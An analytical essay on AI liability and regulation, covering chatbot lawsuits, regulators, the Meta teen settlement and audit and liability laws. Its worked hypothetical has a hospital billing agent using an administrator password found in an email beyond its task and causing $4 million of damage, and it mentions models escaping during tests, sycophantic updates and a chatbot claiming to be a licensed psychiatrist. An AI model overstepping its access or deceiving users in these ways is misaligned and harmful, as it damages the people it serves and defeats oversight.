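The number of cases is still growing. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Rulings expected in late 2026 could decide some of these disputes, according to a survey of AI litigation on Mondaq. But on 1 December, almost 20 months after Adam's death, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated it as an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

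### What did the companies change, and why?

Companies changed their chatbots long before any court ordered them to. The timing of each change suggests what prompted it, although companies often faced several pressures in the same month.

| Date | Change | What had just happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI asks Italian users to confirm their age and lets people object to the use of their data in training | Italy's privacy regulator had ordered it to stop using Italians' data | Regulator |
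| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a suicide helpline and new limits for minors | Garcia sued the same day | Lawsuit and the publicity it brought |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier | Lawsuits, though the work must have begun before |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a ChatGPT update that flattered users | Several days of public complaints | Publicity |
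| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines had sued, the FTC had opened an inquiry and the Senate had held a hearing | Lawsuit, since OpenAI promised the controls within days of it |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | California had passed a chatbot law, and senators had proposed a national ban on such chatbots for minors | Legislation and regulators, on top of the lawsuits |
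| January 2026 | X restricts Grok's editing of images of real people | Public outcry, temporary bans in two countries and several official investigations | Regulators and publicity |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating the ages of ChatGPT users | It had promised this on the day of the Senate hearing | Lawsuits and Congress |

The effects of a lawsuit are hard to separate from the effects of its publicity. The Raines' complaint contained long extracts from their son's conversations, and newspapers printed them the day it was filed. OpenAI published a post about its safeguards that day and admitted that they could become less reliable in long conversations. It may have been worried about a jury, or about parents reading the news. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within about four days of releasing it, though nobody had sued over it, which suggests that publicity can be enough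 to make a company act.

The biggest change was Character.AI's decision to stop teenagers from having open-ended chats. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, so the lawsuit didn't produce it quickly. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, but it had little reason to mention the lawsuits, since a plaintiff could have used that against it. It faced a dozen claims and a new law due in January, and would probably have had to act even if one of these pressures had been missing.

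All the changes in the table except the Italian one were formally voluntary, so a company could reverse most of them without breaking a court order. For example, a new owner of Character.AI could let teenagers back in unless a statute or an agreement with the states prevented it.

### What have regulators enforced?

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first to force a change to a major chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Eleven days later the Garante announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after making the changes in the table. No lawsuit over a chatbot has produced a binding order nearly as quickly.

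In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, fined OpenAI €15 million for using personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, among other breaches. OpenAI appealed, and press reports in March 2026 said that a court in Rome had annulled the fine. The Garante had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, from using Italians' data in February 2023 because the app had no effective way to keep children out. Two years later it fined Replika's developer €5 million and said that the app's age checks were still inadequate.

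Under privacy law, these authorities can act against a chatbot that collects children's data unlawfully, but they have no general power to decide how it should respond to suicidal teenagers. The Garante's age checks might still protect some of those teenagers by keeping them off the service.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test their chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry, so it would have to open a separate case to punish anyone for what it learned. More than a year later, none of the seven appears to have faced a public penalty from the study.

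The FTC has completed cases about other uses of AI. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also made DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", pay $193,000 and stop making claims it couldn't support. Neither company was a frontier developer, but in the Rite Aid case the FTC took a harmful system out of use without having to calculate each customer's loss.

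The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models were four months old in December 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that the EU had begun enforcing its AI Act, but it named no company that the EU had acted against. The Commission seems not to have announced any fines under these powers since then. It can ask a developer for documents without announcing it, so it may have done more than outsiders can see. The risk of a fine may also have made developers more careful before August, just as the risk of damages can before a lawsuit.

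Regulators can move quickly when a harm is visible to everyone. In the first days of 2026, people used Grok, the social network X's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Within about two weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. X announced restrictions a few days later. The European Commission also opened a case that month under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that was already in force.

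### Why are attorneys general a mixed case?

A suit by an attorney general is public enforcement, but it usually comes after people have been hurt, and the state has to convince a court. A state suing over deceptive safety claims doesn't have to prove that the app caused a particular child's death, as a bereaved family would. State consumer laws also set penalties for each violation, so no one has to calculate damages for that death.

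Texas settled an early case of this kind in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The state considered the company's advertised error rate misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but the settlement, which bound no other company, required it to explain its accuracy figures and tell hospitals about the risks.

States have since begun to act against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May after one of the company's characters allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety and deceptive practices, according to Mondaq's survey. None of these cases has produced a final judgment. Schatz's *Connecticut AG* reports that William Tong, the state's attorney general,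 has an open inquiry into OpenAI and told Politico that the states would lead in building a regulatory system for AI. Tong therefore expects his office to do some of the work that Congress might otherwise give to a federal agency.

### The closest completed comparison

AI companies may soon face lawsuits like those already brought against social-media companies. Thousands of families, schools and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, claiming that the companies designed their apps to keep children hooked. Courts choose a few of these cases for early "bellwether" trials, which help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

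In the first trial, in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Later cases ended in settlements or withdrawals, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit*. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* (2026) reports that one school district received about $27 million, more than its annual budget. In November, Snap settled two days before opening statements in another trial. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling kept Snap's chief executive off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

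The states' case against Meta went further. They sued in October 2023, after investigating for several years, and went to trial on 18 August 2026. Their claims relied heavily on internal research and messages from discovery, according to the privacy group EPIC. One slide shown at the trial read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Daily Journal reports that the witness said he didn't remember writing it, and that the settlement came early the next morning. If the slide reflected company policy, Meta had treated some fines as a cost of doing business, which is the usual worry when an agency's penalties are too small.

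Meta's settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to news reports and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026), but Meta has promised much less. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the agreement and reached a ceiling of $17.21 billion, including $459 million to resolve a separate dispute over data that Facebook shared with outsiders. About $5 billion of the total depends on what Meta's competitors do, so Meta has guaranteed about $12.2 billion over ten years, which is roughly 19 days of its advertising revenue at the rate of spring 2026.

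New Mexico went to trial alone and won more per resident than the states in the national deal. Its judgment of nearly $1 billion came to about $445 per resident, compared with $40 to $50 under the deal, according to a business professor quoted in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). However, Meta can still appeal a judgment, while the other states have a signed agreement. In October, another New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over privacy and hate speech. Meta plans to appeal and may never pay the full amount.

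### A lawsuit that produced a rulebook

The agreement reads much like agency rules. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists its main terms. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must hide the number of likes, silence notifications during school hours and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. The judge signed the settlement the same day California called it "proposed", so these terms are now court orders. Meta must carry out most of them within months.

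The rules are more detailed than anything a jury could have written. Watching a video doesn't count toward the two hours if the video is at least 22 minutes long and hasn't been padded to reach that length. If Meta buys age-checking software, within a year that software may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. The rules came out of more than two years of private negotiation, without the public comments that an American agency normally has to invite.

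An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with its teen social media settlement for five years, with access to the company's staff, raw data and internal messages. The auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the states to keep the reports confidential, and critics who point out that the agreement does not change infinite scroll.

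Meta denied liability, and the agreement expressly sets no standard of care, so a family suing Snap can't simply cite the two-hour limit as the level of care the law requires. The agreement is still meant to spread its rules to other companies. The states receive the extra $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by similar limits and the richest of them pay comparable sums. If that happens, Meta's own limits also become stricter.

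In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. A month later TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. The officials who negotiate with TikTok and YouTube now have a financial interest in one company's preferred rules. This looks like the influence that critics fear organised groups will have over agencies, although here it came through a lawsuit. Rules shared by all the apps may still be good for teenagers, who can easily switch between them.

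A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* tried to estimate the rules' effect. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* reports that the researchers used phone records from 1,803 young Android users. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps would have affected only 7.7% of them, while the same limit across all five platforms in the study would have affected 63.1%. The midnight block looked more effective, since it would have affected 77.8% of the teenagers who used Meta's apps. These figures don't measure whether anyone's mental health would have improved. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in social-media lawsuits.

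The agreement doesn't apply to AI companies. Meta would owe the extra money only after new apps of a defined kind adopted the same limits, and the definition excludes apps that are mainly AI chatbots. But Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement is a warning to AI developers, and that they won't get five to seven years to work out how to treat children.

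### How do the two records compare?

| | Time to an outcome | Money | Product changes | Effect on other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | 15 months from the death to a ruling, 23 to a settlement | Secret | Several, all voluntary | A persuasive ruling |
| Raine and related cases | No verdict almost 20 months after Adam Raine's death | None reported | Parental controls and age estimates, both voluntary | None yet |
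| States v. Meta | 34 months from the complaint to a court order | At least $12.2 billion over ten years | Detailed and compulsory | Payments that encourage competitors to join |
| Garante and ChatGPT | 11 days to an order, 21 months to a fine | €15 million, reportedly annulled | Age question, privacy notices and a right to object | Enforces a law that already binds everyone |
| FTC chatbot inquiry | Open since September 2025 | None public | None ordered | None yet |
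| Commission and general-purpose models | Powers since August 2026 | None public | None public | The AI Act already binds every developer it covers |

Companies have paid far more over AI in court cases than to regulators, but very little of the publicly known money was for physical or mental harm from AI. The largest known payment by an AI company is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for downloading pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Copyright law lets a court award a fixed minimum for each work without proof of the owner's loss, so Anthropic could estimate how large a verdict might be. A family suing over a suicide has no such minimum and must also prove what caused the death.

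How quickly an authority acts depends on its powers. The Garante was quick because it could stop a service first and argue about the fine later. When the European Commission has to prove a complicated breach, it is no faster than a court. In May 2024 it opened a case about how Facebook and Instagram treat children. By July 2026 it had issued two sets of preliminary findings, on children under 13 and on addictive design, but it still had not imposed a fine when the American states got their court order that August.

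Regulators have a clearer advantage in setting standards for companies that aren't party to a case, because a statute covers every company it describes, including those nobody has investigated. Courts set such standards when they publish decisions on the merits, which settlements prevent. One of the few AI cases to reach such a decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and had worked to reduce them. According to Mondaq's survey, the decision is narrow because the journalist who got the answer knew it was false. The decision still gives developers a reason to document their precautions.

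Lawsuits can also lead to standards by prompting legislation. California's governor signed "Adam's Law", on companion chatbots, in September 2026. According to an article on Mondaq, it and related laws followed the social-media trials. The trials drew attention to the problem and legislators wrote the rules, so neither deserves all the credit.

### Harms that the record leaves out

The most important result of AI lawsuits and regulation would be the number of people they kept from being hurt, which nobody can count. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, and a new safeguard lowers the expected number who die by suicide in a year from 100 to 90. The number could easily change by ten from one year to the next by chance, so the company couldn't tell from those figures whether the safeguard had worked, and the families of the ten who were saved wouldn't know that it had helped them.

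The known lawsuits are also an unusual sample. A parent who finds hundreds of pages of conversations on a child's phone has evidence that few other victims of AI, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program, will have. In one employment case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has preliminarily allowed older job applicants, potentially millions of them, to sue together, but that case hasn't produced a verdict on the software either.

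Almost all of this evidence concerns harm to consumers, workers or copyright owners. No court has tried a claim over a catastrophic AI harm, and no regulator appears to have fined a developer for creating the risk of one. The break-in at Hugging Face came closer to such a harm than anything in the table, but has led to requests to preserve documents and no known judgment or fine.

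## How can regulation and liability be combined, and what does each combination cost?

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with AI companies separately. Italy's order to OpenAI didn't help any family sue, and no family's suit obliged an agency to act. Legislators can connect the two by deciding how a rule affects lawsuits. In Shavell's model, a minimum standard and liability work well together only if victims can still sue developers that meet the standard, which suggests that legislators should make this decision carefully.

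### Four links between a rule and a lawsuit

Suppose a law requires the developer of the billing agent to pass a yearly audit. The auditor checks that the agent has no function for searching old files for passwords. Removing that function cut the chance of ruined servers to 2%. The developer passes, but a month later the agent finds an administrator's password in an email, uses it, and costs the hospital $4 million.

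The developer could also have bought a monitor that stops the agent from using passwords it wasn't given. The monitor costs $30,000 and would have cut the remaining chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $60,000 of expected harm. Buying it would leave society $30,000 better off, but the audit doesn't require it. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much passing the audit would protect it in court.

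If the developer had failed the audit, the hospital could use that as proof of negligence, but only if the law was meant to prevent this kind of harm. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a law requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading. An AI law aimed only at biological weapons would likewise do little to help a hospital prove negligence over ruined servers.

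Treating a breach as proof of negligence gives the developer a strong reason to pass the audit but doesn't affect a developer that has passed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a jury would call it careless to run the agent without the monitor. The remaining expected harm is $80,000, so the developer buys the monitor because it would otherwise expect to pay $48,000 in damages.

A court can also treat compliance as evidence of care, as American courts do by default. The jury hears that the developer passed its audit but may still decide that a careful developer would have done more. If this lowers the chance of a verdict for the hospital to 45%, the developer expects to pay $36,000 and still buys the monitor, though by a small margin. Below 37.5%, going without the monitor would be cheaper.

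A legislature can go further and make compliance a complete defence. In 1995 Michigan barred most product liability suits over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had withheld information from the agency or bribed an official. The state repealed the law in 2023. Under a similar law for AI, the hospital's suit would end when the developer produced its audit certificate. The developer would expect to pay nothing, so it wouldn't buy the monitor. The legislature could make the audit cover monitors too, but someone would have to tell it that they exist, and a developer that knows has little reason to do so.

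The fourth link is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including tort law. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst during heart surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue over the catheter's design under state law because the FDA had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who lost an arm because of an injected drug keep her award, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress had not written a similar bar for drugs.

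Preemption like that in *Riegel* acts as a complete defence for a developer that passed a federal audit. But a state that regretted it couldn't repeal it, as Michigan repealed its own defence. Preemption can also remove the states' own safety rules, even if the federal rule is poor. It need not protect a developer that breaks the federal rule, because *Riegel* still allows state suits that enforce the same requirements as the FDA's.

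| Effect of the audit in court | Chance that the developer loses after passing | Expected damages without the monitor | Gain from buying the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing proves negligence | 60% | $48,000 | $18,000 |
| Passing is evidence of care | 45% | $36,000 | $6,000 |
| Passing is a complete defence | 0% | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Federal law preempts the claim | 0% | $0 | −$30,000 |

The percentages are invented. The table assumes that the hospital always sues, the developer can pay, and a developer with the monitor would never lose. Under strict liability, the audit wouldn't affect the verdict. The developer would expect to pay $80,000 without the monitor and $20,000 with it, so it would gain the full $30,000 that society gains.

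A complete defence still has some advantages. It lets developers know exactly what they must do to avoid a lawsuit, which a jury can't tell them in advance. It also gives them a reason to join a voluntary scheme, which is how Ball wants to use it.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. If it joined and passed, nobody could sue it in tort over a user's misuse of its models.

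Ball limits the protection from liability to cases of misuse, based on a comparison with older technologies. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, but a homeowner can sue a power company whose neglected line starts a fire. Ball expects AI to become as basic as electricity and thinks no company could pay for all the harm people do with it. He would keep a developer liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during a test and defrauded strangers. Claims under civil rights and consumer-protection statutes would still be allowed, and the protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

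The comparison between AI developers and power companies is weaker than it looks, because a power company can't tell how its customers use electricity, while an AI developer can often watch for dangerous requests and train its model to refuse them. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a developer can take the main responsibility for.

The protection probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's case, because the billing company gave the agent a lawful task and nobody asked it to break in. But the developer would argue that giving an agent so much freedom was misuse, and a court would have to settle that first. If a criminal had steered the agent into the hospital's network, the protection would apply. The hospital could then sue only the criminal, who would be hard to find and probably unable to pay.

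Developers would have a reason to choose the easiest certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. The commission would also review each licence periodically. To keep certifiers independent, the law could make their staff sell any shares in AI companies, limit how many of them came from the industry, and bar people who had recently left the industry from certifiers' boards.

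The threat of losing protection works better when revocation is more likely. Suppose a developer values the protection at $50 million a year and would save $3 million a year by using a lenient certifier. If revocation would leave it unprotected for a year, the developer should avoid the lenient certifier only when the chance of revocation is above 6% a year. If it could find another certifier within three months, the chance would have to be above 24%. Serious accidents may be too rare for the commission to catch lenient certifiers that often.

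The commission might also hesitate to punish so many companies at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained, and many people thought this was one reason prosecutors didn't take KPMG to trial over its illegal tax shelters in 2005. A commission with three certifiers would face the same difficulty. It could instead fine certifiers, or make them post bonds to be forfeited for negligent work, but Ball's outline includes neither.

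Another problem with voluntary entry is that it would tend to attract the developers whose models do the most damage when misused. If certification costs $5 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $1 million for misuse will stay out, while one that expects to pay $50 million will join. Auditing the developers that join would be useful, but they would also stop paying for the damage. Some lawsuits would continue, because victims would claim gross negligence and use discovery to look for it.

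Ball offers softer versions. For example, the protection could apply only to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the court would assume the developer was careful unless the victim proved otherwise. He expects some developers to decline to join on those terms. In the audit example, a presumption that cut the hospital's chance of winning to 25% would lower expected damages to $20,000, and the developer wouldn't buy the monitor. Even a softer version can therefore remove the incentive to do more than the certifier requires.

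The scheme's main advantage is that certifiers could know more about the technology than an agency would. Several certifiers could test different methods at the same time, and one could specialise in agents and another in open models. They could also pay better salaries than an agency. This partly answers Weil's objection that officials can't keep up with the technology, though certifiers would still have to find out things that developers themselves don't know.

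### What California enacted

Ball was a fellow at the policy organisation Fathom when he made his proposal. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, names Fathom as the source of a similar Californian bill. In its original form, the bill would have given a developer an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence "powerful".

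The reward shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that legislators first replaced the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treated compliance in much the same way. The hospital could still sue and win, and the developer would still have a reason to buy the monitor.

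The wording makes it relevant that an audit was performed, whether or not the developer passed, so the audit could help either side. Under a companion law, AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If last year's report recommended the monitor and the developer ignored the advice, the hospital's lawyers would want the jury to read it. The chance of a verdict against the developer might then rise from 60% to 80%, and its expected damages to $64,000.

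This gives a developer a good reason to act on an auditor's advice, but it also gives a nervous developer a reason to avoid an audit, which SB 813 doesn't require. Failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability, although a plaintiff could probably still cite the failure as evidence. The audits may also miss the hospital's problem, because they cover the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, and no California law is specifically about agents and stray passwords.

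SB 813 mainly concerns who is qualified to audit AI. By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a tougher one for advanced safety. Under the final law, auditors propose their own tests and methods when they apply, so the state relies on them for much of the knowledge.

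The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 adds that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out these audits. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can join the developer soon after approving its controls. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register, but this wouldn't reduce the legal protection of the auditor's other clients, who had little to begin with.

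Both laws have been enacted, and SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. Courts will not be able to weigh audits under SB 813 until the state has recognised standards for them, which may take another year.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois makes audits mandatory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety information, as California and New York already do, and to undergo an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other two states' frontier laws requires such an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

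The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models, but the developer writes the framework and decides how much to promise. A developer that promises to test every agent against 500 attacks and runs 450 has broken its promise, even though it ran nine times as many tests as a competitor that promised 50 and ran them all. A clean audit is therefore better evidence of a company's honesty than of its models' safety, and a developer that expects strict auditors may promise less.

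According to a guide by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Publication should make it harder to get away with a very weak framework, because researchers and journalists can compare the reports. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is very little for a frontier developer.

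The act gives injured people no right to sue for a violation, but the hospital could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the published report as evidence. Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. They might not do so here, because the act is about catastrophes and the hospital's loss was much smaller. If a court did, the prospect of a $4 million verdict could matter more to the developer than the fine.

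A similar requirement may become national law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's effect on lawsuits would depend on whether the final version addressed them.

### Europe makes harm easier to prove

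The American audit laws mostly don't change what a victim has to prove in court, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet. Free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity does not. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If a patient whose condition worsened during the three days when the hospital's servers were down presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. This disclosure is narrower than American discovery,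 but considerably more than most European countries had offered claimants. If the developer refuses to disclose the documents, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it.

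Breaking a safety rule therefore counts against the developer, but obeying one gives it little protection. Compliance is a defence only if the law's requirements caused the product's defect. Passing an audit wouldn't protect the developer from liability, so it would still have a strong reason to buy the monitor.

But the developer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer can't plead its own ignorance. Even so, the defence could protect frontier developers when nobody understands why a model did what it did. Member states can restrict the defence, and the industry will presumably lobby them not to.

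The directive wouldn't help the hospital itself. Only people, not organisations, can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as the servers. The hospital would have to rely on its country's ordinary law of fault.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such a claim easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused what the system did. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, for any kind of damage that national law recognised. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. In Europe,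 a patient injured by an AI agent may therefore soon have a much easier case than the hospital whose servers the agent destroyed.

### Two liability bills in Congress

American supporters of liability want Congress to settle some of the questions that have slowed the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Courts could then no longer dismiss a product claim on the ground that a chatbot is a service.

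PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express warranty, and a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The hospital would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, so the bill is less radical than Weil's strict liability. It would help the hospital mainly by settling whether an agent is a product. The bill would also restrict unfair liability waivers, which might help the billing company if it had signed one.

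The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could probably offer victims more protection but not less. The federal law might override a state law that gave certified developers a complete defence, as Ball wants. In that case, the hospital's developer would keep its incentive to buy the monitor even if a state later tried to shield the developer from liability.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which has an obvious interest because it represents plaintiffs' lawyers. Its chief executive praised the bill in a Senate Judiciary Committee release. In May 2026 the bill's official status was still "introduced", and neither chamber appears to have passed it since.

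The AI Agent Accountability Act is much closer to the hospital's case. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would create by statute the kind of duty that Ramakrishnan thought courts would have to borrow from the anti-hacking law.

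Every frontier developer tests its models' hacking skills, so few developers could deny knowing about those skills. The words "had reason to know" also mean that a developer couldn't protect itself by cancelling the tests. The hospital would still have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable. The developer's clean audit would be useful evidence that they were reasonable, though nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests it would be a complete defence.

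Criminal liability can deter executives at a nearly bankrupt company, who may not care about damages the company can't pay but will still care about going to prison. Prosecutors would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, though, and the fear of prison might make executives block useful work, such as helping a hospital find its own weak passwords. The bill, which has not become law, would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences, without waiting for a victim to sue.

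### A federal duty that overrides the states

A third group of senators wants to combine a duty of care with advance approval. The majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating such a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

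The senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). As with a safety case, the developer would have to explain why its steps were reasonable, and an official rather than a jury would judge the explanation. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. If the developers ran them, officials would learn mainly what the developers chose to measure.

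The power to block a release might prevent some catastrophes that liability can't deter. The size of the drawback depends heavily on how much state law the bill removed, which could depend on its wording. In *Riegel*, the statute displaced state "requirements", and the Supreme Court held that these included tort duties. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after a boat's propeller killed his wife, a passenger. The federal boating law displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court held that those words did not cover ordinary tort claims and let him sue.

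If Congress used the broader wording, the hospital might have to rely on a federal duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce. The duty would concern biological weapons and similar dangers, so an official might never look at stray passwords. The developer would have no financial reason to buy the monitor, and the hospital could no longer obtain the developer's internal messages through discovery. If the agency was weak or took the industry's side, no state could make up for it.

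Congress could avoid most of this by overriding the states' AI regulations while expressly preserving tort claims. Developers would then follow one set of rules before release and remain liable for harm that those rules didn't prevent. They would still face juries in 50 states, though Weil thinks critics exaggerate that problem.

The case for a federal law that overrides even the states' regulations has weakened. California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly identical definitions and requirements, except that Illinois also requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this framework as the basis of a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". A company that can already comply with all three laws at once gains less from a federal replacement, unless the replacement is weaker.

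No text of the Senate draft was public in mid-September 2026, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed it since. The reported terms don't make clear whether injured people could sue under the new duty or keep their state-law claims.

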